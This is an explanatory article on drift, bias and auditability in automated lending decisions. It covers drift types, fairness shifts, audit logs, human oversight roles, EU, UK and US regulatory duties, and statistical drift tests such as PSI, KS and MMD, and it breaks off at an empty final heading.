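# Model drift, bias and auditability: governing automated decisions made faster than people can review them

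## What are model drift, bias and auditability?

Many organisations leave routine decisions to statistical models. Banks use them to approve credit and block suspicious payments, employers use them to rank job applicants, and trading firms use them to place orders on stock markets. A model learns from past cases how the known facts relate to a later outcome, then estimates that outcome for new cases. Model drift occurs when the cases or their outcomes change after the model goes into use, so that the patterns it learned fit less well. Bias is a difference in how the model treats groups of people, or in how often it makes mistakes about them. Auditability allows an outsider, such as a regulator or a court, to establish later what happened in a single case and whether the decision was right.

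### One application at an online lender

A hypothetical online lender offers credit at web shop checkouts, handles 200,000 applications a day and answers each in under a second.

A shopper wants to pay for a €400 bicycle in instalments. The lender's software gathers the input data: the amount, the shop and the shopper's credit bureau file. The model uses these to compute a score, here an estimated 7% probability that the shopper will fail to repay. The lender has set a threshold of 10%, so the software approves the loan, but it would have refused at 12%. The model may well come from another company. The EU's AI Act calls the organisation that develops a system and puts it on the market the provider, and the organisation that uses it the deployer. A lender that builds its own model can be both.

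The lender learns whether an approval was right only after 90 days or more, when the shopper has either paid or not. That result is the outcome label, and the wait for it is the blind period. By the time the first labels for one day's approvals arrive, the lender has decided another 18 million applications. Refused applicants never produce a label, because nobody can observe how they would have repaid a loan they did not get. The lender may receive complaints from them months later.

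The label is also less reliable than it looks. *A Decision-Support Audit Protocol for Supervision Drift in Proxy-Labeled Credit-Risk Prediction* (Shoeibi, Shabanpour and colleagues, 2026) treats default on a granted loan as a stand-in for credit risk, not a direct measure of creditworthiness. For example, a shopper who withholds an instalment because the bicycle never arrived still counts as a defaulter.

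### Three kinds of drift

X stands for the input data and Y for the outcome. P(X) describes the mix of applicants, P(Y) how common default is, and P(Y|X) how likely default is for an applicant with given data. *Investigating the Robustness of Knowledge Tracing Models* (2025), a study of software that predicts students' answers, gives the standard classification of drift by which of these distributions changes.

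In covariate drift, P(X) changes while P(Y|X) stays the same. For example, the lender signs up a chain of student bookshops and gets many more young applicants with thin credit files. Each kind of applicant repays as before, but the model was trained on few applicants like these. In prior shift, P(Y) changes while P(X|Y) stays the same. A recession raises the share of applicants who default, but defaulters and good payers each still resemble those of earlier years. In concept drift, P(Y|X) changes. Shoppers might start to take several instalment loans at once from rivals that do not report to the credit bureau, so that applicants with clean credit files default more often than before.

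Usage of "concept drift" varies. *A Survey on Concept Drift Adaptation* (Gama, Žliobaitė and colleagues, 2013) applies the term to any change in the joint distribution of inputs and outcomes, and calls a change in P(Y|X) "real" concept drift. The narrow sense is useful because it identifies drift that may not show up in the input data. The survey's example is a reader of property news who has just bought a home and starts looking for a holiday house. The same articles keep arriving, but different ones are now relevant. A lender in that position sees an ordinary stream of applicants and learns of the change from defaults, after the blind period.

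Prior shift and concept drift overlap. By Bayes' rule, P(Y|X) = P(X|Y)P(Y)/P(X), so a rise in P(Y) alone also changes P(Y|X). The odds of default rise by the same factor for every applicant, so the ranking of applicants stays the same but the model's predicted probabilities are all too low.

Shoeibi and colleagues found a similar pattern in data from LendingClub, a US online lender. In the data, 15.6% of the 2013 loans and 23.3% of the 2016 loans ended in default. Models trained on the 2013 loans ranked the 2016 borrowers as well as the earlier ones, though neither ranking was very good. The default probabilities they predicted for 2016 were inaccurate, and a single uniform correction removed 64 to 93% of that error. The researchers needed the 2016 outcomes to compute the correction, so a lender still in its blind period could not have done the same. They also don't know why the default rate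 was higher in 2016. The data leave out loans that were still running, so the 2016 data may include too many early defaults.

This kind of error is expensive for the checkout lender. If the odds of default rose as much as they did in the LendingClub data, an applicant with a score of 8% would have an actual default risk of about 12.5% but would still be approved under the 10% threshold. This would happen with no visible failure. *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* (Nirujan, Paudel and Ginde, 2026) points out that processor and memory readings can stay normal while a model's performance declines.

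The opposite mistake is to blame a model when its measured performance falls for another reason. In *A Counterfactual Diagnostic Framework for Explaining KS Deterioration*, Wang (2026), who validates models at Citigroup, warns that a new product or sales channel changes the mix of borrowers, which can lower measured performance even if the model sorts each kind of borrower as well as before. Wang therefore rules out chance first, then changes in the business, then covariate drift, before suspecting the model itself.

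### Bias, and how drift can create it

The lender can measure bias as a difference in treatment or a difference in error. Its software treats women and men differently if, for example, it refuses 20% of women and 15% of men. A difference in error is harder to measure because it depends on who would have repaid. The usual measure is the false positive rate, which for the lender is the share of good payers whom the model flags as likely defaulters. Both kinds of difference matter most between protected groups, meaning people who share a trait, such as sex or ethnicity, on which the law forbids discrimination. A difference alone does not establish whether the lender has broken that law.

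Two other uses of the word "bias" cause confusion. Statisticians call an estimate biased when it misses the true value in one direction on average. A model that understates everybody's risk by two points is biased in this sense, but it may treat women and men alike. A model that overstates women's risk by two points and understates men's by two has no average error if there are equal numbers of each. Automation bias is people's tendency to accept a machine's output and neglect the evidence against it.

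Drift can make a model treat two groups differently even if nobody changes the model. Asiaee and Aryan (2026), in *Fairness Under Group-Conditional Prior Probability Shift*, proved this for the case in which default rates change differently by group while the characteristics of defaulters and good payers within each group stay the same. Suppose a model flags 60% of future defaulters and 10% of good payers in each of two groups, and 5% of each group defaults. A lender that refuses everyone flagged will refuse 12.5% of both groups (0.05 × 60% plus 0.95 × 10%). If a factory closure then raises one group's default rate to 15%, the model still flags 60% of defaulters and 10% of good payers in each group, so its error rates remain equal, but the lender now refuses 17.5% of that group and 12.5% of the other.

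The lender is now biased if judged by refusal rates but not if judged by error rates, although its software and threshold are the same as before. The meaning of a flag has also changed. About 51% of flagged applicants in the first group would default, against 24% in the second. Asiaee and Aryan also show that no useful model can keep refusal rates equal both before and after such a shift, unless the changes in the two groups happen to be in one exact ratio.

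Results from real data are less clear-cut than the theorem. Davis, Dorn and colleagues (2025), in *Emerging algorithmic bias*, trained models on 2013 surgery records from the US Department of Veterans Affairs to predict death, readmission and pneumonia within 30 days, then tracked the models' performance for ten years. The records covered 1.74 million operations. The gap in accuracy between women and men widened in all three models. In the pneumonia model, however, the quality of the predicted probabilities became more equal, because it fell for men and held steady for women. Updating the models on recent data returned the accuracy gap to near its original size for readmission but did not change it for pneumonia.

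The evidence from credit is thinner. *Fair and Explainable Credit-Scoring under Concept Drift* (2025) reports a gap between racial groups that varied between roughly one and three percentage points over the test years, although the model design did not change. The variation was modest, and the largest shifts occurred in a simulated recession. Still, together with the hospital results, this is reason enough not to assume that the result of a fairness check at launch will last.

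### Auditability

The lender needs records to show drift or bias. It can compare this month's scores with last year's only if it kept last year's, and it can compare groups only if it knows or can estimate who belongs to each one.

Investigating an individual case requires more information. Suppose the lender refused a shopper with a score of 12%, and the shopper complains four months later. An investigator has to find the data as they stood when the shopper applied, the version of the model then in use, the threshold in force and the person who authorised it. The investigator can then rerun the case to see whether the model gives 12% again, and test the decision against the rules that applied at the time, for instance by checking how the lender treated similar applicants. The records that make this possible form an audit trail.

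*Can AI be Auditable?* (Verma, Padh and Thelisson, 2025) defines auditability as the capacity for systematic, independent evaluation against set standards, whether or not the system is explainable. A system is explainable if a person can understand how the model got from the data to the score. A system can have either property without the other. A scorecard that adds points for income and deducts them for missed payments is easy to explain, but if the lender overwrote the points table in March, nobody can check a refusal from February. A model made of thousands of decision trees is hard to explain, but with full logs an auditor can rerun any case and compare outcomes by group. Explanations make an auditor's work easier, but they cannot replace a missing log.

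What an audit can find depends on what the log contains. Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D (2026) show this in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* with a synthetic log for a loan-servicing program. The program had no data field for gender but guessed it from names, and they planted a disparity in its proposals. Among accounts of equal risk, their audit found that the program proposed a freeze or other adverse step about six percentage points more often when it had guessed that the holder was a woman. The audit could find this because the log included the guesses, which a log of only inputs and decisions would have left out.

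### People in, on and over the loop

Somebody must also act on what the figures and records show. The obvious safeguard is to have a person approve every decision, but that would take a very large staff. At five minutes each, 200,000 applications a day require about 16,700 hours of review. If each reviewer works seven hours, the lender needs about 2,400 reviewers on duty every day of the year, and every shopper waits at the checkout for at least five minutes. Faster review needs fewer people but gives them less time to think. Darapaneni and colleagues describe a reviewer at a loan company who goes through about 300 proposals a day, which allows 84 seconds for each in a seven-hour day. At that pace, the checkout lender would still need 667 reviewers.

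So most of the lender's decisions have to go out without prior approval, and people have to take other roles. The usual terms for these roles are in, on and over the loop. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) distinguishes the first two by how the person affects the decision. When a person is in the loop, the system can't produce a decision without their contribution. A person on the loop can stop or change what the system does, but it runs by default. If the person is away, applications pile up in the first case and go through in the second.

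A person over the loop sets goals and limits and reviews aggregate results. Baum and Laux treat periodic review and limits set in advance as varieties of on-the-loop control, whereas Darapaneni and colleagues give the role its own name. The separate name suits fast systems. Baum and Laux give the example of a car's emergency brake, which acts too quickly for anyone to correct in the moment, though a person can adjust its sensitivity beforehand. Similarly, a person can set limits in advance for loan decisions that take less than a second, but can't correct each one as it happens.

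| Position | At the lender | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|
| In the loop | An analyst approves each loan above €2,000 before it goes out | Rubber-stamping under time pressure |
| On the loop | A duty officer watches refusal rates live and can pause the system | Fading attention, too many alerts |
| Over the loop | A committee sets the threshold and reviews monthly results by group | Late discovery of harm to individuals |

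Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026) object in *Humanwashing* that the term "human in the loop" has come to imply a safety that the systems now in common use do not have. *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (2026) argues that an approval step provides no oversight when someone approves as a matter of routine. EU law on high-risk systems accordingly requires more than a human presence.

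What the person can do also depends on the figures they see. After the factory closure, a duty officer whose screen shows only the overall refusal rate sees it rise from 12.5% to 15% (if the groups are of equal size) but cannot tell that the whole increase falls on one group. The committee works from repayment figures that are at least 90 days old. Nirujan and colleagues reviewed 44 studies of machine learning in production and found that existing tools detect, document or govern separate parts of the process, but rarely connect live warnings with a model's history and the people accountable for it. In a lender with that problem, the engineers get the drift alarm and the compliance department gets the log of refusals, but the person who can change the threshold gets neither.

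## Who is obliged to monitor, record and oversee?

As of December 2026, a lender's obligations depend mainly on where it operates and whether it is a bank. The EU's AI Act contains the most detailed duties to monitor models, keep logs and provide human oversight, but they do not apply until December 2027. Data protection law already gives people in the EU and the UK rights against fully automated decisions. US regulators have published guidance for banks that partly overlaps with the AI Act, but they do not penalise a bank simply for departing from it.

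### Which systems the AI Act covers

The Act applies its heaviest duties to "high-risk" systems. The European Commission's *AI Act* overview lists credit scoring that can deny someone a loan and software that sorts CVs among them. Providers of some listed systems can avoid the classification by showing that the system poses no significant risk. This exemption does not cover systems that profile people, and a credit score is a profile, so the checkout lender's model is high-risk.

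Software that blocks suspicious payments is not usually classed as high-risk. A system falls outside that class if its main purpose is to detect fraud, according to Mondaq's *High risk AI in financial services*. Trading algorithms are not on the high-risk list either, and have their own rules.

Articles 9, 12, 14, 15 and 72 of the amended Act bind the provider, while Article 26 binds the deployer.

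| Article | Bound | Duty | Example at the lender |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9, risk management | Provider | Identify and reduce risks throughout the system's life, and test it against metrics and thresholds fixed in advance | Fix before launch how many good payers the model may wrongly flag |
| 12, logging | Provider | Build the system so that it records events automatically | Every score leaves an entry |
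| 14, human oversight | Provider | Design the system so that people can oversee it effectively | Live refusal rates and a pause control |
| 15, accuracy | Provider | Reach an "appropriate" level of accuracy, keep it consistent, and declare the metrics in the instructions | State how well the model ranks applicants |
| 26, use | Deployer | Follow the instructions, appoint competent overseers, monitor the system, keep its logs for at least six months and inform the people affected | Train the duty officer and tell shoppers about the model |
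| 72, monitoring after sale | Provider | Collect and analyse performance data throughout the system's life | Compare predicted with actual defaults |

A lender that builds its own model has the duties of both provider and deployer. If it buys the model, the provider has to monitor performance, but only the lender knows who repaid. Article 72 refers to data that deployers "may" provide, and Article 26 requires the lender to inform the provider "where relevant". Neither article clearly obliges the lender to send its repayment records, so a careful provider would require this in the contract.

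The lender must also suspend the system, and tell the provider and the authorities, if it has reason to think that normal use may endanger health, safety or fundamental rights. Drift that leads the lender to refuse many more people from one ethnic group might meet that test, but drift that only costs the lender money would not.

A financial institution satisfies the deployer's duty to monitor by complying with the internal governance rules in EU financial law, but it still has to appoint competent overseers.

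### What Article 14 requires

Human oversight under the European Commission's text of *Article 14* starts with design. The provider has to build the system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use, with measures that match its risks, its autonomy and its setting. The provider can build these measures into the software or specify them for the deployer to carry out. Either way, the system must enable the overseers, "as appropriate and proportionate", to:

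- understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it for anomalies and unexpected performance;
- remain aware of automation bias;
- interpret the output correctly;
- decide in a particular situation not to use the system, or to disregard, override or reverse its output;
- intervene, or halt the system in a safe state with a stop button or similar procedure.

Nothing on this list requires a person to approve each decision. But for remote biometric identification, such as matching a face in a crowd to a database, the article says at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before the deployer acts on it. EU or national law can waive this requirement for policing and border control.

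So the checkout lender can probably comply with a duty officer on the loop and a procedure for reversing refusals. But reversal is a limited remedy, because the shopper gets the answer in under a second and may have paid another way or given up on the bicycle by the time an analyst overturns the refusal.

The article also covers what overseers are able to do, not how well they do it. A provider could deliver a system with clear screens and a working stop button to a lender whose duty officer never looks at them. Article 26 partly closes that gap by requiring the deployer to choose people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. It sets no minimum number of overseers and no maximum caseload, and leaves the deployer free to organise its own resources.

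### When the duties start

These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, which the European Parliament and Council adopted in July 2026, postponed most of them a few days before that date. Under the new Article 113, the postponed duties apply from 2 December 2027 for the stand-alone systems listed in Annex III of the Act, including those used for credit scoring and recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 for high-risk systems built into regulated products, such as medical devices. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* gives the same dates.

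Legislators made the change because technical standards and national authorities were not ready on time, which made compliance more burdensome than expected. Parliament approved it by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2026) press release.

The postponement covers Articles 9, 12, 14, 15 and 26 but does not mention Article 72, which is in a different chapter. Providers have therefore formally had to monitor their high-risk systems since August 2026. But this duty has little to apply to, because the postponement also covers the article that defines a high-risk system and the requirements providers are supposed to monitor against.

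Some models may remain exempt for much longer. Under the amended Article 111, the Act applies to a high-risk system already on the market or in use before the start date only if its design changes significantly afterwards. The lender could launch a model in November 2027 and run it unchanged for years without taking on any of the duties in the table. This is odd for a law concerned with performance over a system's lifetime, because a model that nobody updates is the most exposed to drift. The exemption may also discourage updates, because the text does not settle whether retraining on new data counts as a significant change in design. Providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if the design does not change.

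Once the duties apply, national authorities can fine a provider or deployer that breaches them up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized firms, the limit is the lower of the two figures, and the 2026 amendments extended this to somewhat larger "small mid-cap" companies.

### Rights against automated decisions

The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) warned companies not to mistake the postponement for a broad pause in regulation. For the lender, the main reason is that the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has applied since May 2018.

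Article 22 of the GDPR restricts decisions that rest solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. The regulation's preamble gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example. A firm may take such decisions only if they are necessary for a contract with the person, if a law authorises them, or if the person explicitly consents. If it relies on a contract or consent, it must let the person obtain human intervention, express their point of view and contest the decision. The maximum fine for a breach is €20 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

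This is oversight on request, and it needs far fewer reviewers than checking every decision. Suppose the lender refuses 12.5% of its 200,000 daily applicants and one in fifty of those contests the refusal. At five minutes each, the resulting 500 daily reviews take about 42 hours, or six reviewers, compared with roughly 2,400 to review every application. However, no one reviews the other 24,500 refusals, including any that were wrong.

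In December 2023, in case C-634/21, the EU's Court of Justice limited firms' ability to argue that a decision is not "solely" automated because a person comes at the end of the process. A lender had refused a German woman a loan after the credit agency SCHUFA gave it a poor score for her. She asked SCHUFA how it had reached the score. SCHUFA outlined its method but withheld the details as a trade secret, and argued that it only supplied information while its customers made the decisions.

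The court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the firm that receives it "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into a contract. According to the German court that referred the case, an insufficient score almost always led banks to refuse the loan. The judges reasoned that if only the bank's final step counted, applicants would be unable to get an explanation, because the bank would not know how the score was produced and the agency would not have to explain it. The ruling matters to any lender that buys scores, but it does not specify how much weight counts as "strong".

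Lenders face a further duty under the EU's revised Consumer Credit Directive, whose rules member states had to apply from 20 November 2026. If a creditworthiness assessment involves automated processing, the applicant can ask the lender for an explanation and a human review. This duty applies even when the decision is only partly based on the processing, so a lender cannot avoid it by adding a human reviewer.

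The UK has moved towards a more permissive rule. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced the British version of Article 22, with effect from February 2026. Firms no longer need one of the three special grounds for an automated decision, unless they use sensitive data such as health or ethnicity. When there is "no meaningful human involvement" in a significant decision, they must still tell people about it, let them respond, and offer human intervention and a way to contest it. Anyone judging whether involvement was meaningful must consider, among other things, how far the decision rests on profiling, and ministers can add detail by regulation.

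California's rules are more specific about what the human reviewer must do. They took effect in January 2026, and businesses that already use automated technology for significant decisions have until 1 January 2027 to comply. A reviewer counts as involved only if they know how to interpret the output, analyse it alongside other relevant information, and have authority to change the decision. Without such a reviewer, the business must give notice before using the technology, explain its use on request and, with some exceptions, let people opt out.

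An analyst who sees only a score and an "approve" button would fail this test, however senior they are. One who has the full file but only 84 seconds per case might pass on paper, so much depends on whether anyone checks how the work is done. California's list of significant decisions includes lending, but the underlying statute has a large exemption for personal information that financial firms handle under the Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act, a federal privacy law. The rules will therefore matter more to employers than to the checkout lender.

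In 2024 Colorado passed a law that would have required developers and deployers of high-risk AI to take reasonable care against discrimination, with risk programmes and impact assessments. The legislature delayed its start to June 2026, then replaced it with a less ambitious law in May 2026, before it took effect. The new law applies from 1 January 2027 and concentrates on notices, explanations of adverse decisions, correction of wrong data and human review. New York City's older and narrower law on bias audits of hiring tools remains separate.

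In the UK and California, the rules on automated decisions do not apply when a human reviewer is sufficiently involved, which gives firms a reason to overstate how involved their reviewers are. The AI Act's duties, however, also cover systems that only assist a human decision, so adding a reviewer does not remove them.

### Guidance for US banks

SR 11-7, a 2011 supervisory letter, was the main US text on model monitoring until the three federal bank regulators replaced it on 17 April 2026. Many banks had built their model departments around it. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), also called SR 26-2, leaves more to each bank's judgement.

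Its advice on monitoring suits the problem of drift. A bank should check whether a model still performs as expected when products, clients, data or market conditions change, and consider adjusting or rebuilding it if not. It should also compare predictions with real outcomes and document the model's design and limits. The guidance calls for "effective challenge", meaning criticism from experts who are independent of the model's developers and have enough standing to get the model changed. All this applies to models from outside vendors, even if the vendor keeps the code secret.

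The guidance does not cover non-bank lenders, and the regulators expect it to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. The checkout lender would fall well below that even if it were a bank. If it approves 175,000 loans a day, and they average €400 and run for 90 days, it never has more than about €6.3 billion outstanding. Smaller banks can still come within the guidance if they rely heavily on complex models, as this lender does.

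SR 26-2 also excludes generative AI, which produces text or other content, and agentic AI, which carries out tasks by itself, on the ground that they are new and changing fast. If a lender used an ordinary model to score credit and an AI agent to negotiate repayment plans with late payers, SR 26-2 would cover the scoring model but not the agent.

The definition of model risk has become narrower as well. SR 11-7 covered "adverse consequences" from decisions based on wrong or misused model output, while the 2026 text refers to adverse *financial* consequences. A model that refuses good payers from one group may cost the bank very little. The bank's duty not to discriminate comes from elsewhere, chiefly the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, which also requires lenders to give specific reasons for a refusal.

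The guidance is not binding, and the regulators state that they will not criticise a bank for failing to follow it. In a footnote, however, they keep the power to act against legal violations and "unsafe or unsound practices" that result from poor management of model risk. An examiner therefore cannot object to a skipped validation alone, but can object if it contributed to unsafe lending.

On 4 November 2026, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, addressed part of what SR 26-2 leaves out. Its bulletin *Super Intelligence* (2026) announced a framework for OCC examiners, intended mainly for generative and agentic systems. Following an executive order of autumn 2026, the OCC now uses "super intelligence" to mean the technologies it previously called artificial intelligence and their future promise, not machines that surpass humans.

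The framework has sixteen components, including human oversight, performance monitoring, and documentation and auditability. Its central idea is that controls should depend more on the possible consequences of a failure than on how technically sophisticated the system is. A simple rule-based program that can move money may deserve closer control than an advanced model that only drafts internal memos.

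The OCC framework also covers people in the loop and people on the loop. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's summary, *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), a person on the loop needs both the authority and the "practical ability" to intervene. The choice between the two roles can depend on how much harm an error would do, whether the bank can reverse it, and how many decisions the system makes. Monitoring may need to cover both average performance and rare events that could cause serious harm.

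The framework describes what examiners may look at. As Morrison Foerster point out, it creates no supervisory expectations or enforceable standards for banks. A bank would still be wise to read it, since it indicates the questions an examiner is likely to ask.

### Are the duties too vague?

None of the six AI Act articles sets a drift metric, a maximum loss of accuracy or an interval between checks. Nolte, Rateike and Finck (2025), in *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, read Article 15 as requiring resilience against disruptions to performance, and identify legal challenges and shortcomings in how it does so. One difficulty is that a model can perform consistently by one measure and badly by another. The LendingClub models continued to rank borrowers well, but their default probabilities became unreliable. The provider has considerable freedom to choose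 which measures it declares.

The Act also does not specify how much unequal treatment is unacceptable, or whether to measure it by refusal rates or error rates. Under strict conditions, deployers may use sensitive data to test for bias, but the provision that permits this does not require them to test.

*Automation bias in the AI Act* examines a different weakness in Article 14. The provider is mainly responsible for automation bias and must enable overseers to stay aware of it, but the bias also depends on the design and context of the work. A provider can put a warning on the screen but cannot give a reviewer at the lender more time per case. The paper also predicts that authorities will have trouble enforcing a duty of awareness, and it is hard to see what evidence would prove a breach.

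There is still a good case for flexible rules. A law requiring monthly accuracy checks would be useless to the checkout lender, whose outcome labels take at least 90 days, and too slow for a payments firm that learns of fraud within hours. Requiring a person to approve every decision would end instant credit. SR 26-2 says that similar models at two banks can carry different risks, so what works at one may fail at the other. Detailed rules also cost small firms more relative to their size, and they go out of date quickly. EU legislators accepted part of this argument in 2026, when they dropped a planned compulsory monitoring template and asked the Commission for guidance with a voluntary one.

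A law can let firms choose their methods and still make it possible to show that they have failed. Article 9 requires providers to test against metrics and thresholds they have set in advance, which at least gives an authority a number to hold them to. But this testing duty concerns development and the period before launch. The Act would be easier to enforce if providers clearly had to keep meeting the same thresholds in use, and if deployers had to send them the outcome data needed to check. Neither change would impose a single metric on every industry.

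The objection that the rules are weak is harder to answer in the US, where a bank can miss performance thresholds it set itself and face no criticism for that alone. Supporters can reply that examiners can still act against unsafe practices and that banks have financial reasons to keep models accurate. That reply works well for losses the bank bears itself, but less well when the bank wrongly refuses a good payer, because it then loses only a small profit and usually never finds out.

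In the EU, much will depend on the technical standards that are supposed to specify what words like "appropriate" require in practice. The Commission's guidance on monitoring plans is due by 2 September 2027, three months before the other duties of credit-scoring system providers begin.

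## How is drift detected in a running model?

The usual way to detect drift is to compare recent cases with older ones. An analyst chooses a reference window of cases from a period when the model worked well, and a current window of recent cases. Software measures how far the two windows differ and raises an alarm if the difference exceeds a set level. Someone then has to find out what changed and whether it matters.

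The lender can check its applicants' data and the model's scores for drift as soon as applications arrive, but it has to wait until it knows who repaid to compare error rates.

### Choosing the windows

*A benchmark and survey of fully unsupervised concept drift detectors* (Lukats, Zielinski and colleagues, 2024) examined ten published detectors and found that all compare a reference window of data with a current one, or do something equivalent. Some keep the reference window fixed, for example on the first month after launch, while others slide it forward just behind the current window.

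The choice of reference window affects which changes show up. If the lender's applicants get slightly riskier every week, comparing this week with last week will never show much, but comparing it with the launch month eventually will. But a reference window fixed in March may set off an alarm every December, when people buy presents on credit. The lender could avoid that by comparing each December with the one before.

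Large windows reduce chance variation, but they take longer to fill, and their older cases dilute the effect of a recent change. In the publications they reviewed, Lukats and colleagues found no discussion of how to choose a window that represents a stable period. With about 8,300 applications an hour, the lender can use short windows. A bank with a few hundred applications a month has to wait longer or accept more chance variation.

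### The population stability index

The most widely used statistic in credit scoring is the population stability index, or PSI. The lender sorts its scores into bands and finds the share of applicants in each band, both in the reference window (e, for expected) and in the current window (a, for actual). Then:

PSI = Σ (a − e) × ln(a/e)

The sum runs over all bands, and ln is the natural logarithm. Both factors are positive when a band's share grows and negative when it shrinks, so their product is positive either way. Growth in one band therefore never cancels out shrinkage in another, and PSI is zero only if every share is unchanged.

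Suppose the lender divides its scores into four bands that each held 25% of applicants at launch.

| Score band | Share at launch (e) | Share now (a) | Contribution to PSI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (highest predicted risk) | 25% | 35% | 0.034 |
| 2 | 25% | 25% | 0 |
| 3 | 25% | 22% | 0.004 |
| 4 (lowest predicted risk) | 25% | 18% | 0.023 |

The contributions add up to a PSI of about 0.06 for the lender. By the usual rule of thumb, a PSI below 0.1 means little or no change. Sources differ on where a serious change begins. *Metric Hub* (2026), a library of data quality measures for medical AI, puts it at 0.2, while *A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures* (du Pisanie, Budde and colleagues, 2023) reports a limit of 0.25.

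The rule of thumb treats this PSI as no cause for concern, yet the safest band's share has fallen by 28% and the riskiest band's has grown by 40%. If half of the riskiest band lies above the lender's refusal threshold both before and after the change, refusals rise from 12.5% to 17.5% of applicants, or 10,000 more a day.

### Why fixed limits mislead

Yurdakul (2018), in *Statistical Properties of Population Stability Index*, points out that analysts use these limits without considering how often they cause false alarms or miss real changes. Both rates depend heavily on the number of cases. Two random samples from the same population always differ a little, and small samples differ more.

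*Asymptotic Divergence-Based Monitoring for Data Drift in Production AI Systems* (Ba, 2026) sets out the mathematics, building on Yurdakul's. If nothing has changed, PSI over B bands approximately follows (1/N + 1/M) times a chi-square variable with B − 1 degrees of freedom, which has an average of B − 1. N and M are the numbers of cases in the two windows. With ten bands and 200 cases in each window, PSI therefore averages about 9 × 0.01 = 0.09 when there is no drift.

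The formula gives these values for ten bands and two windows of equal size:

| Cases per window | Chance that PSI exceeds 0.1 without drift | Value that PSI exceeds 5% of the time without drift |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 83% | 0.34 |
| 200 | 35% | 0.17 |
| 500 | 0.3% | 0.07 |
| 200,000 | practically zero | 0.00017 |
| 1,000,000 | practically zero | 0.00003 |

A limit of 0.1 causes constant false alarms with 200 cases, but with a million, a real shift thousands of times larger than chance would produce can stay below it. In the four-band example, a PSI of 0.06 or more would occur by chance about one time in nine if each window held 200 applicants, but practically never if each held a day's 200,000.

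Singh (2026), in *When Drift Detectors cry Wolf*, simulated 30 days of monitoring on US census records, with 14 inputs, no drift and an alarm limit of PSI 0.2. There were false alarms on all 30 days with 50 cases a day, on 29 days with 100, and on an average of 12.2 days with 150 and 1.6 days with 200. The chi-square formula predicts far fewer alarms at 100 cases, even if any single input could trigger one. The formula assumes there are enough cases in each band, so sparse bands probably increased the number of false alarms.

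One remedy is to calculate the limit from the number of bands and cases. In simulations with at least 200 cases per window, *Statistical Properties and Power Analysis of Divergence Measures* (2026) found false alarm rates of 5.2 to 6.4% for PSI with limits designed to give 5%. However, the analyst has to use the right formula. Ba calculates that when both windows are samples of equal size, treating the reference window as exact raises the false alarm rate with five bands from 5% to about 31%.

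Calculated limits have the opposite problem at high volumes, flagging changes too small to matter. In an example from du Pisanie and colleagues, the share of men among 100,000 customers moves from 50% to 50.5%. The change is statistically significant in a standard test, with a p-value of 0.15%, but few lenders would want to rebuild a model over it.

They therefore suggest measures of the size of a change that do not depend on the number of cases. One is the largest relative change in any band, which is 40% in the lender's example. Another is the overlap between the two distributions, which is 90%. A third is a weighted average of the changes, for which they recommend a limit of 0.1, though this is also a rule of thumb. The lender's shift scores 0.115 on this third measure, so it would set off an alarm, while its PSI would not.

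A lender with this much data can rule out chance almost immediately, so it should base its alarm threshold on the consequences of drift. It could, for example, investigate whenever refusals differ from the expected number by more than 2,000 a day. The right threshold depends on how much harm a wrong refusal or a bad loan does, which can't be calculated from a statistical formula.

Rare bands can also distort PSI. A band that grows from 0.1% to 3% of applicants adds about 0.1 to PSI, more than the whole shift in the four-band example. *An Information-Theoretic Framework for Credit Risk Modeling* (2025) warns that a single band can dominate the index and cause false alarms. If a band is empty in only one window, PSI becomes infinite, so analysts often merge bands. Ba recommends switching to the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a related measure that compares each window with the average of the two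 and stays finite.

### Tests without bands, and tests on many inputs

The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, or KS test, works without bands. At every possible score, it compares the share of applicants at or below that score in each window, and its statistic is the largest gap between the two shares. An analyst can also apply it to banded data. In the four-band example, the two safest bands together held 50% of applicants at launch and hold 40% now. No other cumulative share, counting from the safest band, changed by more, so the statistic is 0.10. With 200 applicants per window, a gap must reach about 0.136 to be significant at the 5% level. With 200,000, about 0.004 is enough, so this test also flags very small changes when samples are large.

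The KS test also requires values that have an order, such as income or age. PSI can be used for these and for unordered categories, such as whether someone applied by phone or online.

Checking one input at a time can miss a change in how inputs combine. Suppose large purchases and new accounts are each as common as before, but large purchases now come mostly from new accounts. Every single-input test would pass, although the combination may be a sign of fraud. Multivariate tests look at all inputs together. One of them, maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), starts from a function k that gives any two applicants a similarity score. It then compares the average similarity within each window with the average similarity across them:

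MMD² = average k within the reference window + average k within the current window − 2 × average k between the windows

If both windows come from the same population, applicants resemble those in the other window as much as those in their own, and the result is close to zero. To see how large the result can get by chance, the software pools the applicants, divides them at random into two groups and recalculates, perhaps a hundred times. It raises an alarm if the real value exceeds nearly all the values from the random splits.

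A test that compares all inputs together can miss a change in one of them. When Singh gradually shifted the ages in the census data by up to 20 years and left the other inputs alone, MMD with its default settings detected almost nothing, while the KS test caught the largest shift on up to 90% of days. The result might differ with another similarity function or with a change in several inputs at once, so it supports running both kinds of test rather than discarding MMD.

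### Detectors that watch errors

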